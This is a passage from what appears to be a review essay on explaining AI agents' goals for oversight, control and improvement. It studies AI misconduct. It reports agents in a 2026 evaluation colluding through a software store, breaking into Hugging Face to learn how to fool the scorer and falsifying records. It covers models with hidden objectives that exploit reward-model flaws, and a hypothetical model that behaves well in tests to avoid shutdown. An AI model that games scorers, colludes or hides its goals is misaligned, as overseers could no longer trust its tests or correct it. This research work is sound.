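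People were also overconfident. They felt sure of more than half their answers about the next action, but those answers were hardly more accurate than guesses. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their understanding of these descriptions at 3.50 on average and of the videos at 3.56, although the videos led to nearly twice as many correct answers. The reward forecast had the lowest ratings but the second-highest accuracy, so a researcher who relied on ratings would have ranked these explanations wrongly.

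The participants were members of the public, some of whom found the instructions or explanations confusing. Developers might do better, especially with the reward forecast. Towers and colleagues also treated each agent's training reward as its true goal, although an agent may learn a different one.

That assumption matters a great deal for detecting unintended goals. The winning method showed people a clip from training. For CoinRun, this clip would show the agent running to the coin, and viewers would reasonably conclude that its goal was to reach the coin. The video could therefore be the best of the four explanations and still not reveal goal misgeneralization, because viewers would need to see a level with the coin somewhere else.

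### Easier choices between agents

People have done better when the choice was narrower. In *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022) trained two agents on a small version of Pacman, one to eat food and the other to hunt the ghost. Their method groups situations that the agent often moves between. From each group it selects "strategic states", which many of the agent's routes out of the group pass through. In a building with four rooms, these are the doorways.

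Thirty-two people with technical backgrounds judged ten explanations based on strategic states and ten based on the rules of a decision tree. For each explanation, they chose "eat" or "hunt" as the agent's goal, or answered "unclear". They identified the goal significantly more often from the strategic states. They called fewer than 5% of those explanations unclear, compared with more than 25% of the decision-tree explanations. Intermediate goals therefore seem to convey an agent's purpose better than rules for single actions do, at least when there are only two purposes to choose from.

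*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) uses counterfactual images instead. Suppose there is a ghost nearby and Pacman does not take the shortest path to a pill. The method might generate a similar image without the ghost, in which the agent does take that path. This suggests that the agent was avoiding the ghost rather than missing the route. The paper reports that these images helped people analyse the strategies of three Pacman agents better than an earlier method did. Towers and colleagues, however, compared their own results with those of this study and Septon and colleagues' study of reward bars, and concluded that in all three studies people performed poorly while feeling very confident.

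Huber and colleagues also describe how the earlier method helped people recognize a Space Invaders agent that could not see one kind of object. The object never changed in the counterfactual images, so people could infer that the agent ignored it. This warning is useful, but it concerns what the agent can see rather than its goal.

All these experiments made the task easier than it would be for a developer. The researchers told participants which goals or priorities to consider, while an unintended goal is often one that nobody has thought of.

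### Searching for a hidden objective

Language models can misgeneralize as well. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model from DeepMind, ten examples of evaluating expressions with two unknowns, such as "x + y − 3", by first asking the user for the unknown values. When they asked it for 6 + 2, the model replied, "What's 6?" It behaved as though it had to ask at least one question before answering. The researchers could recognize this pattern from a single reply, but a broader objective may be much harder to find.

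In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether investigators could find a model's hidden objective without a list of candidates. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. First they gave it invented documents describing these flaws, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of the flaws. The model also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, which suggests it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

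Four teams then looked for anything concerning in the model and tried to find the cause. They did not know how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had access to the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing answers, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into features that people can try to interpret.

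This is stronger evidence for the warning premise than the Pacman studies, because the teams had to come up with the goal themselves. But it does not show how much explanations of the model's internal workings helped the successful teams. The team that failed lacked both the weights and the training data, and the lack of either could explain its failure. The teams also knew they were taking part in an audit, whereas a developer might not suspect there is anything to find.

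A follow-up, *AuditBench* (2026) by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, covers 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as excessive deference to the user or secret political loyalties. Asking the models directly does not reveal the behaviour. The researchers gave an AI agent different sets of tools to investigate them.

The agent did best with tools that worked from outside the model, especially those that used another language model to produce a wide range of prompts. Tools for examining the network sometimes helped, but some tools that revealed useful evidence on their own did not improve the agent's conclusions. Similarly, people given reward forecasts often could not identify the goal even when they had the relevant information.

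Models that learned their hidden behaviour from documents were also easier to audit than those that learned it from example conversations. The model in the 2025 audit had learned about the flaws from documents, so it may have been relatively easy to audit.

### More varied tests instead of explanations

If varied prompts work so well, developers might do better to skip the explanations and test their agents in more situations. The CoinRun experiments support this, because anyone who moved the coin could discover the problem by watching the agent run past it, without any knowledge of its network. Such behaviour is also much harder to misread than an explanation of the agent.

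An agent can behave in unintended ways just because it runs for longer than it did in training. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed the monsters but earned no points. The training runs lasted only 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In runs of 200 steps, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after destroying all the monsters. Agents trained on runs of 100 steps did not have this problem.

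One weakness of varied testing, which Arghal and colleagues also noted, is that a model with an unwanted goal might behave well in a test because doing so serves that goal. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that does this so that its developers don't shut it down. More tests of the same kind would not expose it, and neither would videos of its behaviour. Examining its internal workings might expose it, if they contain the knowledge that its developers would object to its plans. But Shah and colleagues warn that if developers use such methods to select models, they may end up with one that hides its goal from those methods too.

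A more ordinary weakness of testing is that someone has to think of the right test. Many things stay the same throughout training, and developers can't vary them all. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that arranged the social life of a user, Alice, before the COVID-19 pandemic. She always met her friends in restaurants, so the assistant learned to book restaurants instead of finding out where she wanted to meet. During the pandemic it keeps booking tables, even when she asks for a video call. Before 2020, few developers would have thought to test for a pandemic.

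Explanations could contribute most to avoiding unintended behaviour, even if they are too unreliable to trust by themselves, like the saliency maps that Atrey and colleagues tested. Developers who already suspect a particular feature and can easily change it should do so and watch what happens, but when they don't know what to change, an explanation can give them a place to start. If it suggested that the assistant's goal was to book restaurants, they could test this within a minute by asking the assistant to arrange a video call.

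## Control

Control is a person's ability to set how much an agent may do alone, to step in at the right moment and to redirect it. Developers can retrain an agent before release, but once it is in use, the people responsible for it need quicker ways to correct it.

Controlling an autonomous agent takes more than predicting what it will do. An airline passenger can follow the plane on a map and forecast every turn, but can't change any of them. An off switch isn't enough either, because someone has to know when to press it, and stopping can be the worst option if the agent is a drone flying over a motorway.

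### What each decision depends on

Suppose a supervisor looks after drones that carry blood samples from clinics to a laboratory, and one of them leaves its usual route.

Someone deciding whether drones may choose their own detours needs to know what the drones are trying to achieve. A drone that aims to deliver usable samples and a drone that aims to stay dry would both fly round a storm. But in light drizzle, the drone that aims to stay dry might wait under a bridge until the samples spoil.

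A drone operator needs to know a drone's plan and its likely result to decide whether to step in. She can ignore a drone that will rejoin its route in two minutes, but not one that is about to cross an airport's flight path. To redirect a drone, she also needs to know what it is responding to, because a new weather report will help if the old one was wrong, but not if the compass is faulty.

An explanation is useful to a drone's operator only if it can change what she does. Suppose that recalling a drone and sending a courier costs £60, and that losing the samples costs £400. Storms cause half of all detours and faulty compasses cause the other half. If she leaves the drone alone, the samples are lost in 5% of storm detours and 45% of compass detours. Without an explanation, leaving a drone alone has an expected cost of £100, so she should recall every drone that makes a detour, at £60 each.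 With accurate explanations, she would leave drones alone when a storm caused the detour, at an expected cost of £20 each, and recall only those with faulty compasses, which would reduce her average cost to £40 per detour.

Now suppose that a fraction $f$ of the faulty drones wrongly report a storm and she believes them. The average cost of a detour in pounds is then:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(20) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[180f + 60(1-f)\right] = 40 + 60f$$

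If more than a third of faulty drones report a storm, she would do better to ignore the explanations and recall every drone.

### What an operator should see

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sets out a model of what military operators should be able to see about an agent. The model is based on research on situation awareness, which describes how people perceive what is around them, understand what it means and predict what will happen next. It divides information about the agent in a similar way.

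| Level | What the operator sees | Example for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State and aim | Current state, goals and proposed actions | It is taking samples to the laboratory and turning east |
| 2. Reasoning | Why it chose those actions, and within what constraints | There is a storm ahead, and it has enough battery for a detour |
| 3. Projected outcome | Likely consequences, chance of success and uncertainty | It will probably arrive 25 minutes late, but the wind may change |

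Chen and colleagues think that all three levels should help an operator decide whether to intervene, but that she may not always need all of them. When she is in a hurry, the proposed action and its projected outcome may be enough.

They do not expect this information to make people trust an agent more in every case, because it should lower their trust in an unreliable one. The aim is for operators to accept good plans and reject bad ones. An operator who rejects a bad plan may still replace it with another bad plan, which Chen and colleagues count as a separate kind of error.

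Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, studied such decisions in an experiment. Participants commanded a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission an agent recommended one plan and offered another as a second choice. Every participant worked with three levels of transparency, so the researchers could compare each person's performance, trust and workload across levels.

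In experiments like this, a single performance score can mislead. Suppose an agent's first choice of plan is right in 80 missions out of 100. An operator who accepts every recommendation makes 80 correct decisions without exercising any judgement. Another operator also makes 80 correct decisions, by accepting 70 of the good plans and rejecting 10 of the 20 bad ones. Only the second operator catches any of the agent's mistakes, and if those are the serious ones, her decisions are much more valuable. Researchers therefore need to report correct acceptances and correct rejections separately.

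Workload matters because an operator who is still reading may miss the moment to step in. Chen and colleagues expect workload to rise with the amount of information on the screen. They suggest that the agent could offset some of this by calculating its chances of success for the operator, and that designers could combine information in a single display. Winikoff's drone study showed that more detail doesn't always help.

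An operator who can see what an agent is doing may still have no way to change it. Chen and colleagues therefore also want interfaces to let operators correct an agent's assumptions, guide its problem-solving and compare alternative plans. Correcting an assumption is straightforward if, for example, a drone uses a weather report that its supervisor can edit. If the drone uses a neural network instead, someone first has to find where the network represents the weather.

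### Editing a target inside a network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for an internal representation of a goal in an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. When the cheese was placed elsewhere after training, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

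In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverged, three distances were enough to predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. Always guessing that it would was right 71.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after accounting for the number of steps, so cheese just behind a wall could attract the agent even when the path to it was long.

The researchers then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the maze. By looking at these grids with the cheese in different places, they found 11 channels with high values wherever the cheese was.

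To test whether the network used these channels, researchers replaced the channels' values with values from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore influenced the agent mainly through the position of the cheese, though other information in them also had some effect.

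Changing just one of the layer's 32,768 values was often enough to send the agent to a different part of the maze. To measure how well this worked, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and targeted each square in turn. They scored each attempt by the geometric mean of the probabilities $p_i$ of the $n$ moves on the direct route:

$$\text{score} = (p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n}$$

In mazes 13 squares across, editing one channel gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all eleven gave 0.695. But a score of 0.65 gives the agent only about a 1% chance of completing a ten-step route without a wrong move, although it could still reach the target after a detour.

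The edits worked less well in larger mazes and for squares far from the agent's usual path to the top-right corner. Putting real cheese on a square attracted the agent more strongly than any edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also tracked the cheese.

Mini and colleagues also recorded how the layer's values changed when cheese was present. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it did not make the agent more likely to. Adding a similar difference for the top-right corner strengthened the agent's attraction to that corner, but subtracting it did not weaken the attraction, so an overseer cannot assume that every such edit works in both directions.

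The channels are described as representing a goal, but the edits may change something closer to a belief. Subtracting the difference often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. Moving the high value to another square seems to make the network respond as if the cheese were there. These edits are useful for redirecting the agent, but they do not remove its tendency to seek cheese or the corner.

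More recent results also show that this kind of control depends on the network. Changes to a single layer could redirect the Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied, but not the language model that Arghal and colleagues tested in a grid world. All three studies used small puzzles in which researchers knew where the target was and could immediately check whether an edit had worked.

### What were the agents after at Hugging Face?

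In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security tasks. About 700 of the agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them had found a way to exchange messages.

In its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, tried to identify the agents' goals. It sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices. They studied about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

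METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked, rather than looking for the answers to their tasks. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way, and they had already worked out the answers by another route. But they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained an answer and reject it if they had broken the rules, so they looked for information at Hugging Face that would help them fool it.

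As far as METR could tell, that belief was false. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Their goal of passing the test explains the break-in only when combined with their mistaken belief about the scorer.

METR had a language model examine 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag every motive it found.

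| Motive | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the language model had to choose each agent's main motive, the two most common were the scorer, for about 60 agents, and solutions or records, for about 30. METR adds that the two were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want records of earlier attempts to learn about the scorer.

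The best reason to believe METR's conclusion is that the agents already had answers but expected the scorer to reject them, so they had little to gain from finding the answers again. One leading agent seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face after other agents found no connection with the tests, but its record ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of time.

The tags are weaker evidence, because METR did not have time to check them carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that assigned them, tended to accept the point of view of the agents it read about, and agents based on the same model made up about 5% of those involved in the attack. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the records, though the only falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI removed some details from the report, but METR says these were not important to the conclusions, except where the report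 notes otherwise.

Knowing the agents' motive helps in deciding what to change. If the agents had mainly wanted answers, OpenAI could have concentrated on protecting the answers. If they were trying to get past an imagined check, it would make more sense to remove the impossible tasks or tell the agents how scoring worked. Nobody has tested whether either change would have prevented the attack.

OpenAI had paused some of its evaluations only days earlier, after heavy use by agents caused a failure in an internal software store on 4 July. It dealt with a security flaw and replaced the store. Replacing the store erased messages that agents had left there. OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July. The new runs included many impossible tasks, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages again. OpenAI could stop the agents, but its changes did not prevent the same kind of behaviour from returning.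 METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its investigation, so its report cannot show whether a better understanding of the agents' aims would have led to a different decision.

The explanation also came too late to help anyone intervene. On 11 July, the share of agents on the message board that had joined the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. METR's team began work more than two weeks later, spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of computing credits. Their findings could help OpenAI decide how to run its next test, but an overseer would have needed at least a rough explanation on the morning of 11 July. The agents' written reasoning might have provided one, since they often acknowledged there that the attack was out of bounds, but monitors can miss such signs.

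### Would stricter limits be enough?

A sceptic could argue that the incident shows a need for stronger barriers, whatever the agents' motives were. If the agents had been unable to reach one another or the internet, they could not have carried out the attack. Such limits don't depend on a faithful explanation or on anyone reading it in time. A drone that physically can't fly beyond a certain distance will stay within it whether it is trying to deliver samples or keep dry.

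This is a strong argument for putting limits first when a mistake could do serious harm. But somebody still has to decide which limits to set, and a rule about which systems an agent may use does not determine what it will use them for. The agents at OpenAI needed access to the software store to install packages, a routine task for programming agents, but that access also gave them a way to communicate. Removing it would have made some legitimate work harder.

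Zhu and colleagues point out that people often can't observe how a language-model agent divides its goal into smaller ones. They want oversight to cover the whole process, from forming the goal to evaluating the outcome. An overseer who sees only requests for permission might approve a series of reasonable steps towards something she would have rejected as a whole.

The supervisor could instead rely on the agent's record and extend its freedom gradually. That works well for common situations, and it may be better than relying on an explanation that nobody has checked. But as the coin-collecting agent showed, an agent can have a good record in familiar situations and still have an unintended goal. Even if the supervisor had seen a drone complete 500 trips in good weather, she would still want to know whether it was trying to deliver the samples before she let it choose its own route in a storm.

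### The legal duty to allow oversight

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The systems that the law classifies as high-risk include certain uses in employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its relevant abilities and limitations, monitor it for unexpected behaviour and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state. If this rule applied to delivery drones, a button that cut the motors in mid-air would not satisfy it. The law also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system. These requirements apply as far as is appropriate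 and proportionate in each case.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them just before that date. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the 2027 date applies to the part of the Act that contains Article 14.

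Article 14 refers to a system's output but not to an agent's goals or plans. This wording suits a program that recommends whom to interview better than one that takes hundreds of actions on its own, since an overseer could understand each action correctly and still not see what the actions would lead to together. Providers of agents may still have to explain goals and plans if overseers can't recognize unexpected behaviour without that explanation, but the article does not specify how much explanation would be enough.

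## Improvement

When an overseer redirects an agent, that corrects one run, but the agent may make the same mistake again. To make a lasting improvement, people need to know what to change, and a performance score rarely shows that. Suppose a warehouse robot and a human packer together get 90 out of 100 orders right. If the robot is misreading labels, its developers should retrain it. If its reward function counts boxes shipped regardless of their contents, they should rewrite the function. If the packer believes that speed matters more than accuracy, someone should correct her. The score is the same in all three cases, but an explanation could show whether the fault lies in the agent, its specified goal, or the understanding of the person who works with it.

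### A Pong player that watched the wrong paddle

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe a fault in an agent from discovery to repair. They built agents that play Atari games through concepts people can read:

1. List the objects on the screen, with properties such as position and size.
2. Calculate relations between them, such as the vertical distance between two objects, using functions that people chose in advance.
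3. Train a small neural network by reward to choose actions from these concepts.
4. Copy the network into a decision tree, which then plays the game.

In Pong, the tree chose its moves mainly by the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. Blüml and colleagues later tested this shortcut by making the opponent stand still. Over 100,000 frames, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may have been the more reliable signal.

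To check what the tree showed, the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The agent's performance fell to the level of random play. So did that of ordinary deep networks, although their importance maps had highlighted the ball as well as both paddles. Blüml and colleagues argue that only changing the game exposes such shortcuts, but here the researchers used the tree to decide what to change, and the resulting test also revealed the fault in agents that had no tree.

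Deleting the opponent from the list of objects and retraining produced an agent that could play both versions of the game. In ordinary Pong, its average winning margin was 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 for the faulty agent and 14.6 for the human reference player. From these scores alone, a developer would have had no reason to repair the faulty agent.

The repaired agent's input never includes the opponent, so it is unsurprising that the agent passes the test in which the opponent is invisible. It is more interesting that an agent can win without information about the opponent, by returning steep shots that the opponent struggles to reach.

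Like Johnson's Debrief, the method needs features that already have names. Delfosse and colleagues took these features from the game's memory, which is almost error-free. For agents that learn from human feedback, Guan, Verma and Kambhampati (2020) propose in *Explanation Augmented Feedback in Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* that people do the explaining. They consider a plain "good" or "bad" too weak a signal, so their method also lets a person mark which parts of the image matter.

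### Retraining from the decisive steps

Developers can also look for the moments that decided a run and give the agent more practice there. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, find these moments by training a second network, the mask. At each step, the mask either lets the agent act or replaces its action with a random one. Its training objective is to keep the agent's expected total reward, $\eta$, as close as possible to the original:

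$$\min\; \left|\,\eta(\text{masked agent}) - \eta(\text{original agent})\,\right|$$

The mask must also replace a minimum share of the actions with random ones, since otherwise it could meet its objective by replacing none. It therefore learns to replace actions where a random one does no harm, and the steps it leaves unchanged count as critical. In Pong, the critical steps are those when the ball is approaching the agent's paddle.

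To compare StateMask with three earlier explanation methods, the researchers made the agent act at random during the stretch that each method ranked as most critical. In all ten games, the reward changed most when the agent acted at random during the stretch StateMask had picked.

They then replayed runs up to the start of the critical stretch and continued training from there. The table shows how many percentage points this added to the agent's win rate.

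| Game | StateMask | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass (simulated wrestling) | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Connect 4 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| DouDizhu (a card game) | 0.5 | 0.2 |

These gains are small, and the comparison was only between ways of choosing the steps, with no baseline of the same amount of ordinary training. The explanations were far more effective for sabotage. Attacking the Pong agent at the 10% of steps that StateMask ranked highest cut its win rate by 85 percentage points. An attacker only needs to know when a mistake would do serious harm, while a developer also needs to know what the agent should do better.

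A year later, much the same team found that practising only from critical steps can make an agent worse, because it becomes too specialized in those situations. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, changed the method in three ways:

1. They simplified the mask's training. It now maximizes the masked agent's reward and earns a small bonus whenever it replaces an action.
2. They mixed the starting points. With probability $p$, the program plays a run with the old policy, finds its most critical state and starts practice there. Otherwise, practice starts at the usual beginning.
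3. They rewarded exploration, so that the agent would try something other than its existing habits.

The reward during practice is:

$$R' = R + \lambda\,\lVert f(s_{t+1}) - \hat f(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Here $f$ is a network with fixed random weights, and $\hat f$ is a network that learns to predict the output of $f$. The prediction is poor in states the agent has rarely visited, so those states earn a larger bonus. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the bonus counts. Starting a quarter or half of the practice runs from critical states worked best, while starting all or none of them from these states worked poorly.

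### Would more training do as well?

Cheng and colleagues provide some evidence on whether RICE improves agents more than simply training them for longer. They compared RICE with continued ordinary training and with a version of RICE that picked its "critical" states at random. Higher numbers in the table are better.

| Task | Before | Ordinary training | Random states | RICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
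| Hopper (simulated robot) | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| Walker2d (simulated robot) | 3,769 | 3,966 | 3,970 | 3,983 |
| Reacher (simulated robot arm) | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.11 | −2.66 |
| HalfCheetah (simulated robot) | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.4 | 14.9 | 15.1 | 16.6 |
| Network defence | −23.6 | −23.6 | −25.9 | −20.0 |
| Driving | 10.3 | 13.4 | 11.7 | 17.0 |
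| Disguising malware from a detector | 42.2 | 49.3 | 48.6 | 57.5 |

RICE did best in every task, but on the simulated robots ordinary training achieved between 76% and 95% of RICE's improvement. In the other four tasks it achieved between 2% and 47%. Choosing states at random generally did no better than ordinary training in those four tasks, which suggests that choosing the right states matters when ordinary training has stalled. However, the malware results vary a lot, and RICE's lead over ordinary training there is about one standard deviation.

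Ordinary trial and error can also free a stuck agent. For a Hopper agent trained with a different algorithm, SAC, more training with SAC did not help much, but switching to PPO did.

RICE needs a simulator that can restart from any chosen state, and training the mask takes extra computation. It also depends on an agent that already reaches most of the useful situations, because the mask has few states to choose from if the agent has barely explored. Practising from a critical state can also waste time, since the agent may already make the best move there. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025), which extends the approach to several agents that share what they learn, lists the amount of computation required among StateMask's limitations.

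Both RICE and ordinary training improve an agent's performance on whatever the reward measures. The Pong player that watched the wrong paddle would probably have had the same critical steps as a sound player, because a random move when the ball arrives loses the point for either. Extra practice at those steps would have rewarded the shortcut again. Nobody has to read RICE's explanations, which only select starting points and do not show what the agent relies on or is trying to achieve.

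A fair comparison would start with copies of the same faulty agent and give each approach the same total budget, including the mask's training and the developers' time. One group of developers would get only scores and could use the whole budget on training, while another would also get explanations. A third group should train its agents on randomly varied versions of the task, since moving the coin in a few levels did much to correct the CoinRun agents. Some of the faults should not show up in the score. The researchers would then test every agent in both familiar and changed situations, and repeat the experiment often enough to separate real gains from luck.

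The same comparison would suit language-model agents, whose developers can change an instruction far more easily than retrain a model. Wang's instruction that the poker agent apply its own rule mechanically is a small example. A stricter test would compare that instruction with the best one someone could write after seeing only the agent's results.

### Improving the statement of the objective

More training can't correct a reward function that rewards the wrong behaviour. In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the ground floor earns more points. The unguided concept-based agent that Delfosse and colleagues trained scored 2,777, close to the human score of 3,035, without completing the level. They added a reward for moving towards the joey, and the new agent completed the level every time. Anyone watching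 could see that the kangaroo stayed downstairs, so spotting this problem didn't require a decision tree.

Rewriting a reward can also introduce a new fault. In a skiing game, the researchers wanted the agent to pass between pairs of flags, so they rewarded it according to its distance from the flags. The agent learned to stop between two flags, so they had to add a reward for speed.

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested whether ordinary users write better objectives when they describe the result they want instead of assigning points. Most participants were new to AI. A goal was a list of facts that should be true at the end, such as "the suitcase is at the exit". A reward function gave points for taking an action while some fact was true. The tasks involved a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger.

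In the main experiment, 15 people watched a video of the desired behaviour in each task and tried to write a goal and a reward function that would produce it. Only 18% of the goals were correct, compared with 47% of the reward functions. The most common mistake was to include a fact that was true only partway through the task. For example, people wrote that the robot should be holding the suitcase, although it put the suitcase down at the end. This made the goal impossible to achieve.

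Rani and colleagues then changed the videos to show when each fact stopped being true. With this version, 73% of the goals and 67% of the reward functions were correct. In a third version, people awarded points for facts without linking them to actions, and both figures were 67%.

The improvement in the second version is the best sign in the study that an explanation can help people state an objective. The explanation shows them which part of their description no longer holds at the end, which a mark of "incorrect" would not. But only five people took part in that version, and they were not the people who had made the original mistakes.

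In the reverse task, another 15 people read a goal or a reward function and chose which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards. Reading an objective therefore seems much easier than writing one, although picking from three videos is also an easier kind of test. A designer could use this by showing people what a robot would do under the objective they have just written, so they can correct it before the robot acts.

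Most participants preferred goals, and 87% found them easier to write. Rewards took about 80% longer to write and felt like more work. The main experiment showed that these preferences were a poor guide to accuracy. The tasks were also simple, with six or seven facts and no chance events. People always saw the behaviour they were meant to describe, whereas someone directing a real agent first has to decide what she wants.

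### Correcting a teammate's idea of the task

When a person has a mistaken objective, an agent can try to infer it from her actions. *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning* (Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes, 2019) presents a method called Reward Augmentation and Repair through Explanation (RARE). It assumes that a teammate who plays badly is reasoning well but has an incomplete understanding of what earns reward.

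Suppose two corners of a grid contain treasure, worth 10 points in the left corner and 100 in the right. A teammate walks towards the left corner. The robot works out what to tell her as follows:

1. Train a policy for each combination of rewards that she might know about. With $n$ parts to the reward, there are $2^n$ combinations.
2. Compare her moves with each policy. Hers fit someone who knows only about the 10 points.
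3. Simulate what she will do next, and how that would change if she learned about one more part of the reward.
4. Choose the single correction that would help most, and interrupt her if the benefit outweighs the cost of interrupting.
5. Tell her what will go wrong and which part of the reward she has missed.

For the comparison, Tabrez and colleagues turn the probability of the observed moves $T$ under each candidate $o_i$ into a score:

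$$P(o_i \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(P(T \mid o_i)\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(P(T \mid o_j)\right)}$$

As printed, this formula barely separates the candidates. Suppose the teammate's moves have a probability of 0.01 if she knows only about the 10 points, and 0.0001 if she knows about both treasures. Her moves are 100 times as likely under the first candidate, but the formula gives that candidate a probability of only 50.2%. Replacing each probability in the exponent with its logarithm would raise this to 99%.

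The researchers tested RARE in a game in which a person and a robot arm fill in a Sudoku grid with colours. When a player picked up a colour for a move that would make the puzzle impossible to finish, the robot interrupted before she placed it. It told one group of players only that the move would lead to failure, and also explained why to another group. Players whose moves never triggered a warning formed a third group.

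Tabrez and colleagues present the results as evidence that RARE is effective. The more useful comparison is between the two groups that received warnings, because they differ in whether the robot gave a reason. People in the third group made no mistakes that the robot detected, so they may have been better players. One of the main hypotheses concerned people's opinion of the robot, predicting that they would find it more helpful if it explained the failure.

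Researchers could test whether a robot's explanation improved a player by giving her a new puzzle without the robot. Finishing more puzzles with the robot would not prove that she had learned anything, because a robot that stops every bad move can help someone finish without ever understanding the rules.

RARE's assumptions limit where it can help. It assumes that a player's mistakes come from misunderstanding the rules, so if she knows the rules but makes a slip, the robot would explain something she already knows. It also assumes that the robot has the complete and correct reward function. A robot that had learned the wrong goal would treat a sensible teammate as mistaken and teach her the same wrong goal.

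### Explanations that question a model

In *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify* (2024), Przemyslaw Biecek and Wojciech Samek argue that explanation research has neglected explanations for improving models. They divide the field into two cultures, "blue" and "red", named after the defending and attacking teams in computer security exercises. Blue explanations are for users and concern trust, ethics and legal rights. Red explanations help developers and researchers explore a model, find its faults and correct them.

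Biecek and Samek think that the two cultures need different standards. A bank customer needs a simple explanation, but an engineer can work with a complicated one if it is faithful to the model and suggests something to do. Requiring every new method to satisfy lay users can therefore hold back tools that were never meant for them. Biecek and Samek would judge a method by whether it measurably benefits its intended users.

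They also reject the idea that any single explanation can be the true and complete one, and recommend looking at a model in several ways. One of their suggestions is to compare models that perform equally well but work differently. For example, the two Pong players had almost identical scores, but only one depended on seeing the opponent.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, Biecek and Samek's main opponent, has argued that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. Biecek and Samek reply that her criticism applies to explanations that make a bad model look acceptable. They think any type of model is worth questioning, because even a readable one can be wrong. The Pong case supports both sides to some extent. The policy was a decision tree and still had a fault, which the researchers were able to find because the tree was readable.

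The paper offers an argument rather than an experiment, and its claim that the red culture is neglected rests mostly on a selection of recent surveys. Biecek and Samek acknowledge that companies may be keeping their best debugging methods to themselves. But the early papers on explainable agents that Anjomshoae and colleagues reviewed fit the claim, since far more of them aimed at trust than at debugging.

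Even if developer tools don't need to be tested on lay users, they still need to be tested on developers, who may misread a chart as confidently as members of the public did in the Pacman studies.

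## Trust

Most users can't retrain an agent, but they can decide when to rely on it. An explanation helps them if it leads them to use the agent where it works well and to check it where it doesn't.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

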